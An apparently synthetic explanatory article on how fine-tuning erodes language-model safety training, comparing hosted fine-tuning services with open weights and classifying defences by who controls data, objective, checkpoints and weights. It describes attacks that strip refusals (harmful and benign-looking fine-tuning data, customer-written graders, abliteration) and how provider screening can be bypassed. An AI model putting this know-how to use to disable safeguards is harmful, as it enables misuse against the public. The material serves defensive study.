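# Hosted Fine-Tuning and Open Weights as Threat Models for Safety Preservation

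## How fine-tuning weakens safety, and why it matters who runs the training

A large language model computes its answers from billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets these by training the model first to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as answering a company's support questions. It usually makes the model better at that purpose, but it can also weaken the model's refusals, sometimes badly and sometimes without anyone intending it.

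People fine-tune models in two settings. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer sends examples to a provider such as OpenAI, which trains the model on its own machines and may or may not give the customer the resulting weights. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, and anyone can download and train them without asking. Many methods are meant to keep a model safe through fine-tuning, and the setting largely determines which ones anyone can apply.

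### What the training changes

A fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with the answer that the model should learn to give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here θ is the weights of the safety-trained model and Δθ is the change fine-tuning makes to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions that come before the conversation), a user message u and a target answer a. Fine-tuning searches for the Δθ that makes the target answers as probable as possible. The formula has no term for safety, so if the examples contain no refusals, it does nothing to preserve the model's refusals.

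Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights. For each large matrix it adapts, LoRA trains two small matrices and adds their product to the large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The saving helps attackers as well as customers. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for the safeguards of open models, names LoRA as one reason those safeguards have become easy to strip.

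Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning. Developers show the model example answers, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model using people's judgements of its answers. Safety erosion is the loss of the behaviour this training produced, so that the model starts to answer requests it used to refuse. The cause is only partly clear. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness.

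Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, found signs of both forgetting and relearning in Llama-2-7B. As the share of harmful examples in the data rose, the model fitted its old refusals less well. Training on harmful examples alone also improved its fit to harmful answers it had never seen. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), a study of models that take sound as input, found that fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the internal detection of harmful requests intact. If text models work the same way, refusal is fairly separate from that detection, which makes it less surprising that a little training can disable it.

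### The 2023 experiments

An October 2023 result from Qi and colleagues made this a research field of its own. For the hosted case, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let them choose only the number of epochs (passes through the data). For the open-weights case, they downloaded Llama-2-7b-Chat and trained it themselves, updating all of its parameters.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained each model for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers from a public dataset. They then tested each model on 330 other harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

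A second experiment trained the model to put obedience first, using ten handwritten examples with no toxic content. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. The third experiment used Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, public datasets of the kind a well-meaning customer might pick. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted), harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat (downloaded weights), before and after |
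|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Llama-2 took five weight updates.

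These figures are historical, because both models are long out of date and the researchers told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing so that the company could change its service. The comparison between the columns is also weaker than it looks, because the two models started from different safety training and the researchers could not see OpenAI's. But the pattern has lasted. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did.

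The damage to safety from fine-tuning on harmless data varies a good deal. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates (bigger steps at each update) and smaller batches generally did more damage. Huang and colleagues saw hardly any rise in harmfulness when they trained Llama-2-7B on a sentiment-classification dataset alone, but they had picked the learning rate partly because it kept harmfulness down. The risk therefore needs to be tested in each case.

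### Measuring harm, and capability beside it

Two kinds of number recur in this literature. The attack success rate counts answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines it, for a model with weights θ, as

$$ASR(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{Judge}(\pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\right]$$

where H is a set of harmful prompts and the judge, often another language model, labels each answer safe or unsafe. If 66 of 330 answers are unsafe, the rate is 20%. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is a strict version, since only a 5 counts.

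A harmfulness score grades how far each answer would help. The most common one today comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is either 1 or 0. A judge model rates how convincing and how specific the answer is on five-point scales, which are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies, is fully convincing and is half specific scores 0.75. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies but has no substance.

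That last property is the reason for the score. Earlier work had reported a 43% success rate for an attack on GPT-4 that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, and its ranking of attack methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39, compared with 0.85 for the StrongREJECT rubric). Those attacks used prompts without changing any weights, but researchers use the same judges on fine-tuned models.

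The choice of prompts and judge can change a harmfulness rate a lot, so a rate reported without them is nearly useless for comparison. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate was 16.1% on their own instructions with GPT-4 as judge. For the same model, the rate was 5.2% on a public set of 520 prompts with a keyword search as judge.

Either measure should be reported with capability, because a damaged model can look harmful or safe for the wrong reasons. When Hossain and colleagues maximized the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to any request but is probably little help with it. They therefore count an attack only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its original MMLU-Pro score. Damage can also lower the harmfulness rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's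 rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch of Alpaca to 23.0% after five, and Qi and colleagues think overfitting had made the model worse at answering questions, including harmful ones. Without a capability measure, a reader could mistake that drop for a recovery in safety.

Their attack with 100 harmful examples, by contrast, mostly preserved capability. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general usefulness, fell from 8.00 to 7.46, while a single epoch of training on the harmless Alpaca dataset lowered it to 6.68.

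Accuracy on the customer's own task is a poor guide to safety. Huang and colleagues found that this accuracy barely changed as they mixed more harmful data into the training set. A customer who checks only whether the new model does its job will not notice if it has become less safe.

### The parts of a threat model

Whether a rise in harmfulness counts against a safety method depends on what the method was meant to withstand. A threat model specifies this by stating who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see, change and spend, and what the defender can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, argues that without a threat model, a defence claim is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. For example, "This model stays safe after fine-tuning" is trivially false if the attacker has the weights and enough money to retrain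 the model from scratch. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), likewise classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur.

In malicious fine-tuning, the attacker usually wants a model that complies with harmful requests and remains capable. Huang and colleagues describe another motive that exists only in hosted services. A customer might train a model to misbehave to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers come from the provider's own servers. That attacker needs embarrassing output more than useful output, so a capability limit like the one Hossain and colleagues use would suit this case poorly.

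Many people who weaken a model's safety through fine-tuning do so unintentionally. A cooperative user fine-tunes for a harmless purpose and would accept a safety measure if it added little burden. Their data may be entirely clean, as with Alpaca, or may contain harmful examples they never noticed, which Huang and colleagues consider more common than deliberate attack. Hosted services and open weights both have cooperative and malicious users. For example, a start-up may train a downloaded Llama on its support tickets, and a criminal may open an account with a hosted service.

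Malicious fine-tuning tends to do more damage than harmless fine-tuning. For each type of training, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their capability limit. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The 0.35 figure is pessimistic for ordinary users, because they don't search for the most harmful settings. Intent matters even more for the choice of training method, because a cooperative user who downloads a model may voluntarily adopt a safer one, while a malicious user will not.

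A provider cannot reliably tell from the data which kind of user sent them. The obedience examples passed moderation, and Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker could search for entirely benign datasets that do the most damage to safety.

An attacker's access and knowledge depend heavily on whether the model is hosted or downloaded. A hosted customer typically controls the uploaded examples and perhaps one or two training options, and sees the finished model's answers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can inspect and alter everything. Qi and colleagues assumed that attackers in both settings would use the default training algorithm, which let one threat model cover both. For the downloaded Llama, this assumption favored the defender, since a real attacker could change the defaults.

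An attacker's budget covers data, computing time and training steps. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines resistance in terms of this budget, requiring the defended model's harmfulness to stay below a chosen threshold at every training step the attacker can reach. Strong resistance means that this holds for unlimited training. The practical version requires only that breaking the defence take more resources than the attacker has, so a claim of practical resistance needs to include a figure for that budget.

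Papers also differ in how much control they assume the defender has, even when they describe the same kind of service. *Antibody* (2026) gives the provider full control over the fine-tuning run. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the provider controls only the safety training before fine-tuning and never sees the customer's data. The second assumption makes defense harder, and success under one assumption does not establish success under the other.

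### Who moves last

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an asymmetry in releasing weights: the defender acts once, before publication, and the attacker controls every update afterwards. The attacker chooses the data, the objective, the learning rate and the length of training, and can do so after studying the defended model. Because the defender has to stop training and publish before the attacker decides how long to train, protection has to hold against more training than the defender ever tested, even if the defender trains for longer too. In most of the paper's tests, which ran an attack for three epochs, it did not hold.

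In a hosted service, the provider does its safety training before the customer uploads data. The provider can then inspect the data, reject or change some of it, choose the training recipe, test the result and decline to serve it. Each of these measures has drawbacks. Qi and colleagues note that inspection raises privacy concerns, and Huang and colleagues add that repeating the full safety training for every customer would take too much computing and might undo what the customer paid for. Still, the provider can respond to the actual data and the fine-tuned model, which a developer who has published weights cannot do.

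Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by several of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments, concluded that breaking the safeguards was "just as easy and affordable" for closed models as for open ones. That was a fair conclusion about GPT-3.5 Turbo as OpenAI then offered it, but OpenAI was making little use of its control over models after fine-tuning. What providers allow and check today varies by service. Once a provider gives the customer the finished weights, it can no longer test, repair or withdraw that copy, and the customer can still modify it.

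## Finding out who controls what in a real service

The labels "hosted" and "open" are too coarse to show which safety-preserving methods a service can use. Six decisions matter, and in practice providers and users divide them up in many ways. These are the control points of fine-tuning. For any service, the questions to ask are these, in the order in which the decisions come up:

1. Who chooses the training data? A provider that receives an uploaded file can reject it, trim it or add safety examples to it.
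2. Who chooses the training objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to raise or lower? Many methods add a safety term to the objective, and only the party that controls it can do that.
3. Who chooses the settings, chiefly the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate? These affect how much safety a model loses even when the data are harmless.
4. Who chooses the checkpoint? A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and two checkpoints from the same run can differ in safety.
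5. Who holds the resulting weights?
6. Who can watch the finished model in use, or stop it?

The quickest place to look is the form or code that starts a training job. The customer controls the settings they can fill in there, and the provider has decided the rest. Whether the job returns a file or just a name for calling the model answers the fifth question and usually the sixth. Documentation is better evidence of what customers may do than of what providers do internally, since providers may run checks they do not describe. The answers also need dates, because services change their terms quickly.

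### OpenAI, while its service lasts

A customer of OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning uploads a file of example conversations, picks a base model and starts the job. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50. In 2023, Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten examples of obedience, so the minimum would not prevent that attack. The customer can set the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, which scales a rate that OpenAI has chosen. The customer can also start from a model produced by an earlier job. A limit on one job would therefore not limit total training, so a threat model should state the attacker's budget across all jobs.

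Customers choose the training objective from a few options the provider offers. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists supervised training, direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement fine-tuning. Customers cannot add a term to the first two objectives. Only OpenAI can implement a safety method that works by changing the objective, even if the customer wants to use it.

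Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the customer much more control. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer uploads prompts and writes a grader, a program that gives each answer a numerical score. For every prompt, OpenAI's system generates several answers with the model, scores them with the grader and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In OpenAI's worked example, half the score comes from an exact match with a reference answer and half from another model's judgement of the explanation.

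In supervised fine-tuning, the provider can read the target answers in the training file. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates the answers and the grader's scores determine which ones are reinforced, so a customer could pair harmless-looking prompts with a grader that rewards bad behaviour. To know what the customer is teaching, the provider has to check the grader and the finished model as well as the data. OpenAI screens the data and tests the finished model before anyone can use it.

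Customers have some choice of checkpoint. For supervised jobs, OpenAI keeps the checkpoints from the last three epochs. For reinforcement jobs, it keeps the three that score highest on the customer's grader over a separate set of prompts. If the grader measures only how well the model answers legal questions, OpenAI may already have discarded the safest checkpoint. The customer can also pause a reinforcement job and test the current checkpoint once it has passed OpenAI's screening.

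The customer never receives weights. A finished job returns a model ID, which the customer puts into requests to OpenAI's servers. Every use of the model therefore passes through those servers, so OpenAI can monitor how the model is used or switch it off.

OpenAI is now shutting down the whole fine-tuning service in three stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to start one. Since 2 July 2026, organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have also been unable to start new jobs. From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will be unable to create them too. Models that customers have already tuned stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.

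That last provision is of limited use because OpenAI announced in October 2026 that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trains a model in the first days of January will have little more than a week to use it. OpenAI had already set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano and for o4-mini, the only model that reinforcement fine-tuning supported. Every model on OpenAI's list of tunable models therefore has a shutdown date. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for longer access, which OpenAI offers only "in some cases".

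The wind-down affects how to read the research, because OpenAI's service has been the standard example of hosted fine-tuning since 2023. A new paper whose attacker is "a customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service" describes someone who can no longer sign up and will soon have no model to train. The wind-down also shows how much control a host has. OpenAI can retire every fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 on its platform on a single day, which no developer can do with published weights.

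### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building applications on AI models, offers both serverless fine-tuning, which uses Microsoft's own computing capacity, and managed compute fine-tuning. These names are unhelpful because the customer handles much of the management under managed compute.

A serverless job looks much like one at OpenAI. The customer uploads data and, in a sample job from Microsoft (2026), sets epochs, batch size and a learning-rate multiplier. Microsoft chooses the training technique, which is LoRA according to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The customer cannot download the fine-tuned model, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older "classic" version of Foundry. Only that customer can use the model, and they can delete it at any time. When content filtering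 is on, Microsoft also screens prompts and answers as they pass through.

Managed compute puts the model's weights on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. The customer again adjusts the learning rate, batch size and epochs in Microsoft's portal. Someone who administers a machine may be able to reach the files on it, so a careful assessor should assume that the customer has the weights unless Microsoft confirms otherwise for the model in question. Foundry's catalogue also has models that customers can download outright. Customers choose where to run these models and are responsible for the data they process.

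Microsoft also hosts fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models, on a different timetable from OpenAI's. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the retirement date for fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two and a half months after OpenAI's shutdown. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models can run for a year after Microsoft stops training new ones. New customers had until 31 March 2026 to gain access. "Fine-tuned GPT-4o" is therefore an incomplete description of a test target, because the host determines who can train the model and for how long.

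Google's service for tuning its Gemini models gives the customer more control over the training objective. Google Cloud offers supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the customer can combine up to 16 reward functions, each with its own weight. A reward function can match text, use a Gemini model to grade the answer, run Python code the customer wrote, or call a separate web service that the customer runs on Google's cloud and that returns a score. With a separate web service, the rule that determines what Gemini learns is in the customer's own program, outside the training job. Google still controls the procedure that turns scores into changes to the model's weights, so it could add its own safety term.

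Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes how customers can set the number of epochs, a learning-rate multiplier and the adapter size, which governs how many new parameters the job trains. Adapter size matters when testing a defence, because a method that works at one size may fail at a larger one. Customers can also compare checkpoints and pick one, and they can keep tuning a model they have already tuned. Google can evaluate the model automatically after training, but customers choose the metrics, so the evaluation may not measure safety at all. Google's sample job, for example, measures fluency.

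The job returns an endpoint, the address where the customer sends requests, and Google serves the model from there. Google has not published Gemini's weights, so a customer it turns away cannot train the same model elsewhere.

Amazon Bedrock, which offers Amazon's Nova models and those of other developers, divides control similarly for ordinary fine-tuning. The customer supplies data and adjusts a few settings, and Amazon keeps and serves the custom model. Nova Forge, which Amazon announced in December 2025, lets the customer intervene earlier in the model's development. At launch, customers could start from checkpoints from earlier stages of Nova's training, mix their own data with data Amazon had curated, and use their own reward functions. They could then run the finished model on Bedrock.

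Nova Forge lets customers choose which training checkpoint to start from. An early checkpoint has probably had little safety training, so a method that preserves existing safety has little to preserve. Someone has to train the model to behave safely, and the threat model should specify whether Amazon or the customer is responsible for that. Nearly all experiments from 2023 onwards start from a finished chat model, so they provide little evidence about this case.

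### When the user writes the training loop

The services so far all accept a job and run it. With Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, the user writes the training loop, the program that decides at every step what the model trains on next. Thinking Machines runs the machines and handles scheduling and hardware failures. The user's program calls a few basic operations, including `forward_backward`, which works out how the weights should change to fit a batch of examples, and `sample`, which draws answers from the current model. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* contrasts this with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offers a more fixed procedure.

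With these operations, a user can build most of the usual training methods and invent new ones. Before Tinker launched, groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley used it for theorem proving, chemistry and agents that use tools. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used it to train Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning. A cooperative user could also add a safety term to the objective, which customers of OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service cannot do, but Thinking Machines would struggle to make an unwilling user keep it.

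Screening is also harder on Tinker, because a user may choose each batch after seeing how the model answered the previous one, whereas OpenAI can scan a complete file before training starts. Tinker's operator could still inspect batches as they arrive, and it can close an account. It also requires all training to use LoRA, which lets many users share the same machines.

Tinker users can download what they have trained. Tinker trains with LoRA, so the download contains only small added matrices. The base models are public, however, so anyone with both parts can assemble the complete model. As with any released weights, Thinking Machines cannot then monitor, repair or withdraw that copy. Testing a model before the download still helps, as long as the provider refuses to release one that fails.

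Other companies sell training on open models that they did not develop. Nebius, a cloud provider, lets customers train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and set the batch size, epochs, weight decay (which discourages large weights) and whether to use LoRA. Customers also set the learning rate directly, whereas OpenAI and Google ask only for a multiplier. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* gives customers more control by having them write the training loop, as Tinker does. Together AI also promises to turn models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into "custom models you own". An assessor should find out whether a service gives customers both contractual ownership of the trained model and a copy of its weights.

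When a customer fine-tunes Llama on Nebius, Meta has already done the model's safety training, Nebius runs the fine-tuning, and the customer chooses the training data. Nebius controls the machines but may not have the safety examples that Meta used. Some methods mix the original safety examples back into the customer's data, and a host without those examples would have to find substitutes.

A company that hosts open models also has less power to stop a determined attacker, because a customer whose dataset is rejected can take the same data and base model to another host or a rented machine. Foundry has this limitation too, since Microsoft has added open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to its hosted fine-tuning. Checks on such services still protect cooperative users from accidents and keep the host from serving a harmful model itself. But they cannot stop the customer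 from making a harmful version of Llama elsewhere, whereas Google's checks on Gemini can keep that customer from getting a harmful version of Gemini.

### Several threat models under one word

The table puts the answers side by side. "Menu" means that the provider offers a fixed set of objectives.

| Service | Data | Objective | Settings and checkpoint | Resulting weights | Watching or stopping use |
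|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closing to new jobs on 6 January 2027) | Customer, subject to OpenAI's screening | Menu; customer writes the grader in reinforcement fine-tuning | Customer sets epochs, batch size and rate multiplier, and picks from three checkpoints | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Microsoft Foundry, serverless | Customer | Menu | Customer sets epochs, batch size and rate multiplier | Microsoft; no download | Microsoft |
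| Microsoft Foundry, managed compute | Customer | Microsoft's training tool | Customer sets epochs, batch size and learning rate | On machines that the customer manages | Mostly the customer |
| Google's Gemini tuning | Customer | Menu; customer can write reward functions | Customer sets epochs, adapter size and rate multiplier, and picks a checkpoint | Google | Google |
| Amazon Bedrock, with Nova Forge | Customer; Nova Forge can mix in Amazon's data | Menu; customer's reward functions in Nova Forge | Customer adjusts some settings; in Nova Forge also picks the starting checkpoint | Amazon | Amazon |
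| Tinker | User | User | User, within LoRA | User, after download | Thinking Machines until download, then nobody but the user |
| Together AI | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer owns the model | Together AI while it serves the model |
| Published weights | User | User | User | User | Nobody but the user |

A service's entry in one column does not determine its entries in the others. Tinker's users control the objective completely, but the weights stay on the company's machines. A serverless Foundry customer has few choices and never gets the weights, even when the base model is public. A paper that specifies only "a fine-tuning-as-a-service setting" could therefore be describing any of the first seven rows. If it proposes a new loss function for the provider to use, OpenAI, Google and Amazon could adopt it without asking their customers, whereas Tinker could only suggest it to its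 users.

Hosted services differ mainly in whether the customer can download the trained weights and whether the base model is already public, both of which are easy to look up. If neither is true, as with Gemini, the provider keeps control for as long as it serves the model. If the customer can download the weights, the provider can act only before the download. If only the base model is public, the provider controls its own copy, but the attacker can make another elsewhere.

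### After full release

When a developer publishes weights, every user gets the control described in the last row of the table. The policy paper *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. News reports from the second half of 2026 give some idea of how people use that freedom.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that by the end of that month a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration had launched a version without many of its safeguards. The startup advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its name comes from "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals someone has disabled by editing its internals. This kind of tampering needs no training data, so a threat model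 limited to fine-tuning would not cover it.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in July. The count was based on labels such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, had put the number at about 7,000 the previous November. The two figures probably reflect different searches, so they do not show a decline. They also don't measure harm, since an upload may have no users and people remove refusals for many reasons. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

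When a customer fine-tunes GPT-4.1, the resulting model has to pass OpenAI's checks, and OpenAI can stop serving it at any time. In 2025, OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of abliterated versions have appeared since. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss or the versions others have made from it.

Hugging Face has some control over distribution. Its rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still on the site, behind a page of conditions that users must accept. Taking a model down makes it harder to find but does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

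The danger of the stripped models depends on what they can do once they comply. The uploader of the surviving GLM-5.3 version says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, but the uploader has an interest in reporting a low figure, and a low refusal rate alone does not show that the answers are any good. Anthropic's tests in September 2026, which Stokel-Walker also describes, are more informative. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. Together, these results suggest that the model can do real harm and that its refusals will not stop someone who holds the weights. More capable open models are likely to follow. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, reports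 that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is helping it close the capability gap with the United States.

Once a model is running on private machines, hardly anyone can see what it does. In January 2026, Vicens reported in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the major platforms' security controls, hundreds of them with guardrails removed. Criminals can take over other people's servers, so the person misusing an open model may not be the one who downloaded or modified it.

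On a hosted service, each attacker has to get a dataset past the provider, and a successful attack gives only that customer a harmful model. With open weights, one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, and everyone else only has to download it. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker, saying that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but that offering the finished models to everyone is a different matter. A developer who claims that a certain amount of computing is needed to break a released model's protection should therefore compare that figure with the means of the best-equipped person willing to publish the result, because the typical misuser's budget is close to irrelevant.

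## Sorting safety-preserving methods by the control they need

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for keeping a model safe through fine-tuning, and their papers mostly explain how the methods work. Someone choosing a method first has to check whether anyone in their setting can apply it. For example, a method that changes the training objective doesn't help a developer who has already published the weights.

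### Three stages at which a method can act

The usual scheme, from a survey by Huang and colleagues, sorts defences by when they act. An alignment-stage method changes the safety training that happens before any customer fine-tunes the model. Vaccine, one of the earliest, shifts the model's internal activations during safety training in the direction that most weakens its refusals, and trains the model to refuse anyway. This is meant to help the refusals survive later fine-tuning, which also shifts those activations.

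A fine-tuning-stage method changes the customer's fine-tuning run. The survey lists four kinds: keeping the model close to its original state, mixing refusal examples into the customer's data, changing the system prompt, and removing harmful examples. Removal happens before training starts, but it belongs here because it changes what the model learns.

A post-tuning method works on the model after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA, for example, compares the weights of a safety-trained model with those of the same model before safety training to find the directions associated with safety, then projects the customer's update onto them. A test that the model must pass before anyone can use it also belongs to this stage.

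The survey's current version adds a pre-training stage for methods that remove harmful text from the corpus the model first learns from. This stage requires similar control to the alignment stage, since the developer finishes both before anyone else has the weights.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, use a parallel scheme of pre-tuning, during-tuning and post-tuning. The two surveys sometimes put the same method in different stages. Huang and colleagues put BackdoorAlign (which they call BEA) in the fine-tuning stage, while Li and colleagues put it in pre-tuning. The provider puts a secret string of 150 random tokens (word fragments) in front of a few safety examples and mixes them into the customer's data. Once the model is in use, the provider adds the same string to every prompt to trigger the safe behaviour. The provider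 therefore has to control both the training data and the finished model's input, but neither stage label shows this.

Security Vectors is also hard to classify. Huang and colleagues call it a post-tuning method because its last step switches off a component of the model, but somebody has to insert that component before training starts, so a company that receives a fine-tuned model cannot use the method.

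### Why the later stages need someone in charge

Hossain and colleagues argue that fine-tuning-stage and post-tuning methods "presuppose centralized control over fine-tuning", which makes them mainly useful to commercial providers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot make users follow a training recipe or apply a repair. Alignment-stage methods remain relevant to both hosted fine-tuning and open weights because their effects are already in the weights, and a hosting provider can add later-stage methods.

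Huang and colleagues agree and defend the field's focus on hosted services. They ask why anyone would attack their own copy of a model, and why the developer should worry about a model that somebody else trained and runs. They add that a user could take some other broken model and claim it came from the developer's release.

These points are mostly about blame, and they are much weaker if the worry is that a criminal gets useful help, because the criminal has an obvious motive and the harm is the same whoever ran the model. Their point that a user with full control can always train harder is stronger. It means protecting open weights will be difficult, but that is no reason to leave the problem out.

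### Four questions to ask of any method

The stage is a useful first clue to who can apply a method, but cases like BackdoorAlign show that it isn't enough. Four questions give a fuller test:

1. When does the method act? The answer should cover every step, including any that happen while people use the finished model.
2. What must its operator hold? This may include the user's data, safety data, the original model, or gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that an example would make to the weights.
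3. Who carries it out?
4. Can the user skip it or undo it?

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a data filter of the same name. The operator first fine-tunes on all the data and tests the result. If it fails, the operator uses gradients to score how far each example would push the model away from refusing, removes the worst examples and trains again. If no filtered version passes the tests, the operator rejects the job. The operator therefore needs the user's data, the original weights, at least one harmful prompt to compute the scores, a reliable safety test and the authority to turn a customer away. Hu and colleagues recommend the method to providers of fine-tuning services. Someone who has downloaded a model has no customer to turn away but can meet all the other requirements.

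*EnchTable* (2025) describes a repair applied after fine-tuning. The operator needs the fine-tuned model, the model from before fine-tuning, and a safety-trained model with the same architecture, but does not need the training data or any knowledge of how the fine-tuning run went. A provider, a regulator, or a company that has downloaded someone else's fine-tuned model could use this method.

A provider can host a model without having access to the user's data. In the threat model of *Safety Anchor* (2026), the provider hosts the model but cannot see the customer's private training data, and has only a set of high-risk questions. The provider could not use GradShield, which needs customer data, but could still use the alignment-stage method in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, which does not.

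An operator who has safety data may still have the wrong data. Huang and colleagues note that many defences assume a stock of harmful questions with harmful answers, and that a test is meaningful only if these differ from the attacker's examples. Li and colleagues warn that a defence may fail or even backfire when the type of harm in the defender's examples does not match what the attacker is after.

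A company other than the model's developer can also apply an alignment-stage method. For example, a company that hosts Llama can apply one to its own copy before accepting any customers, if it has suitable examples.

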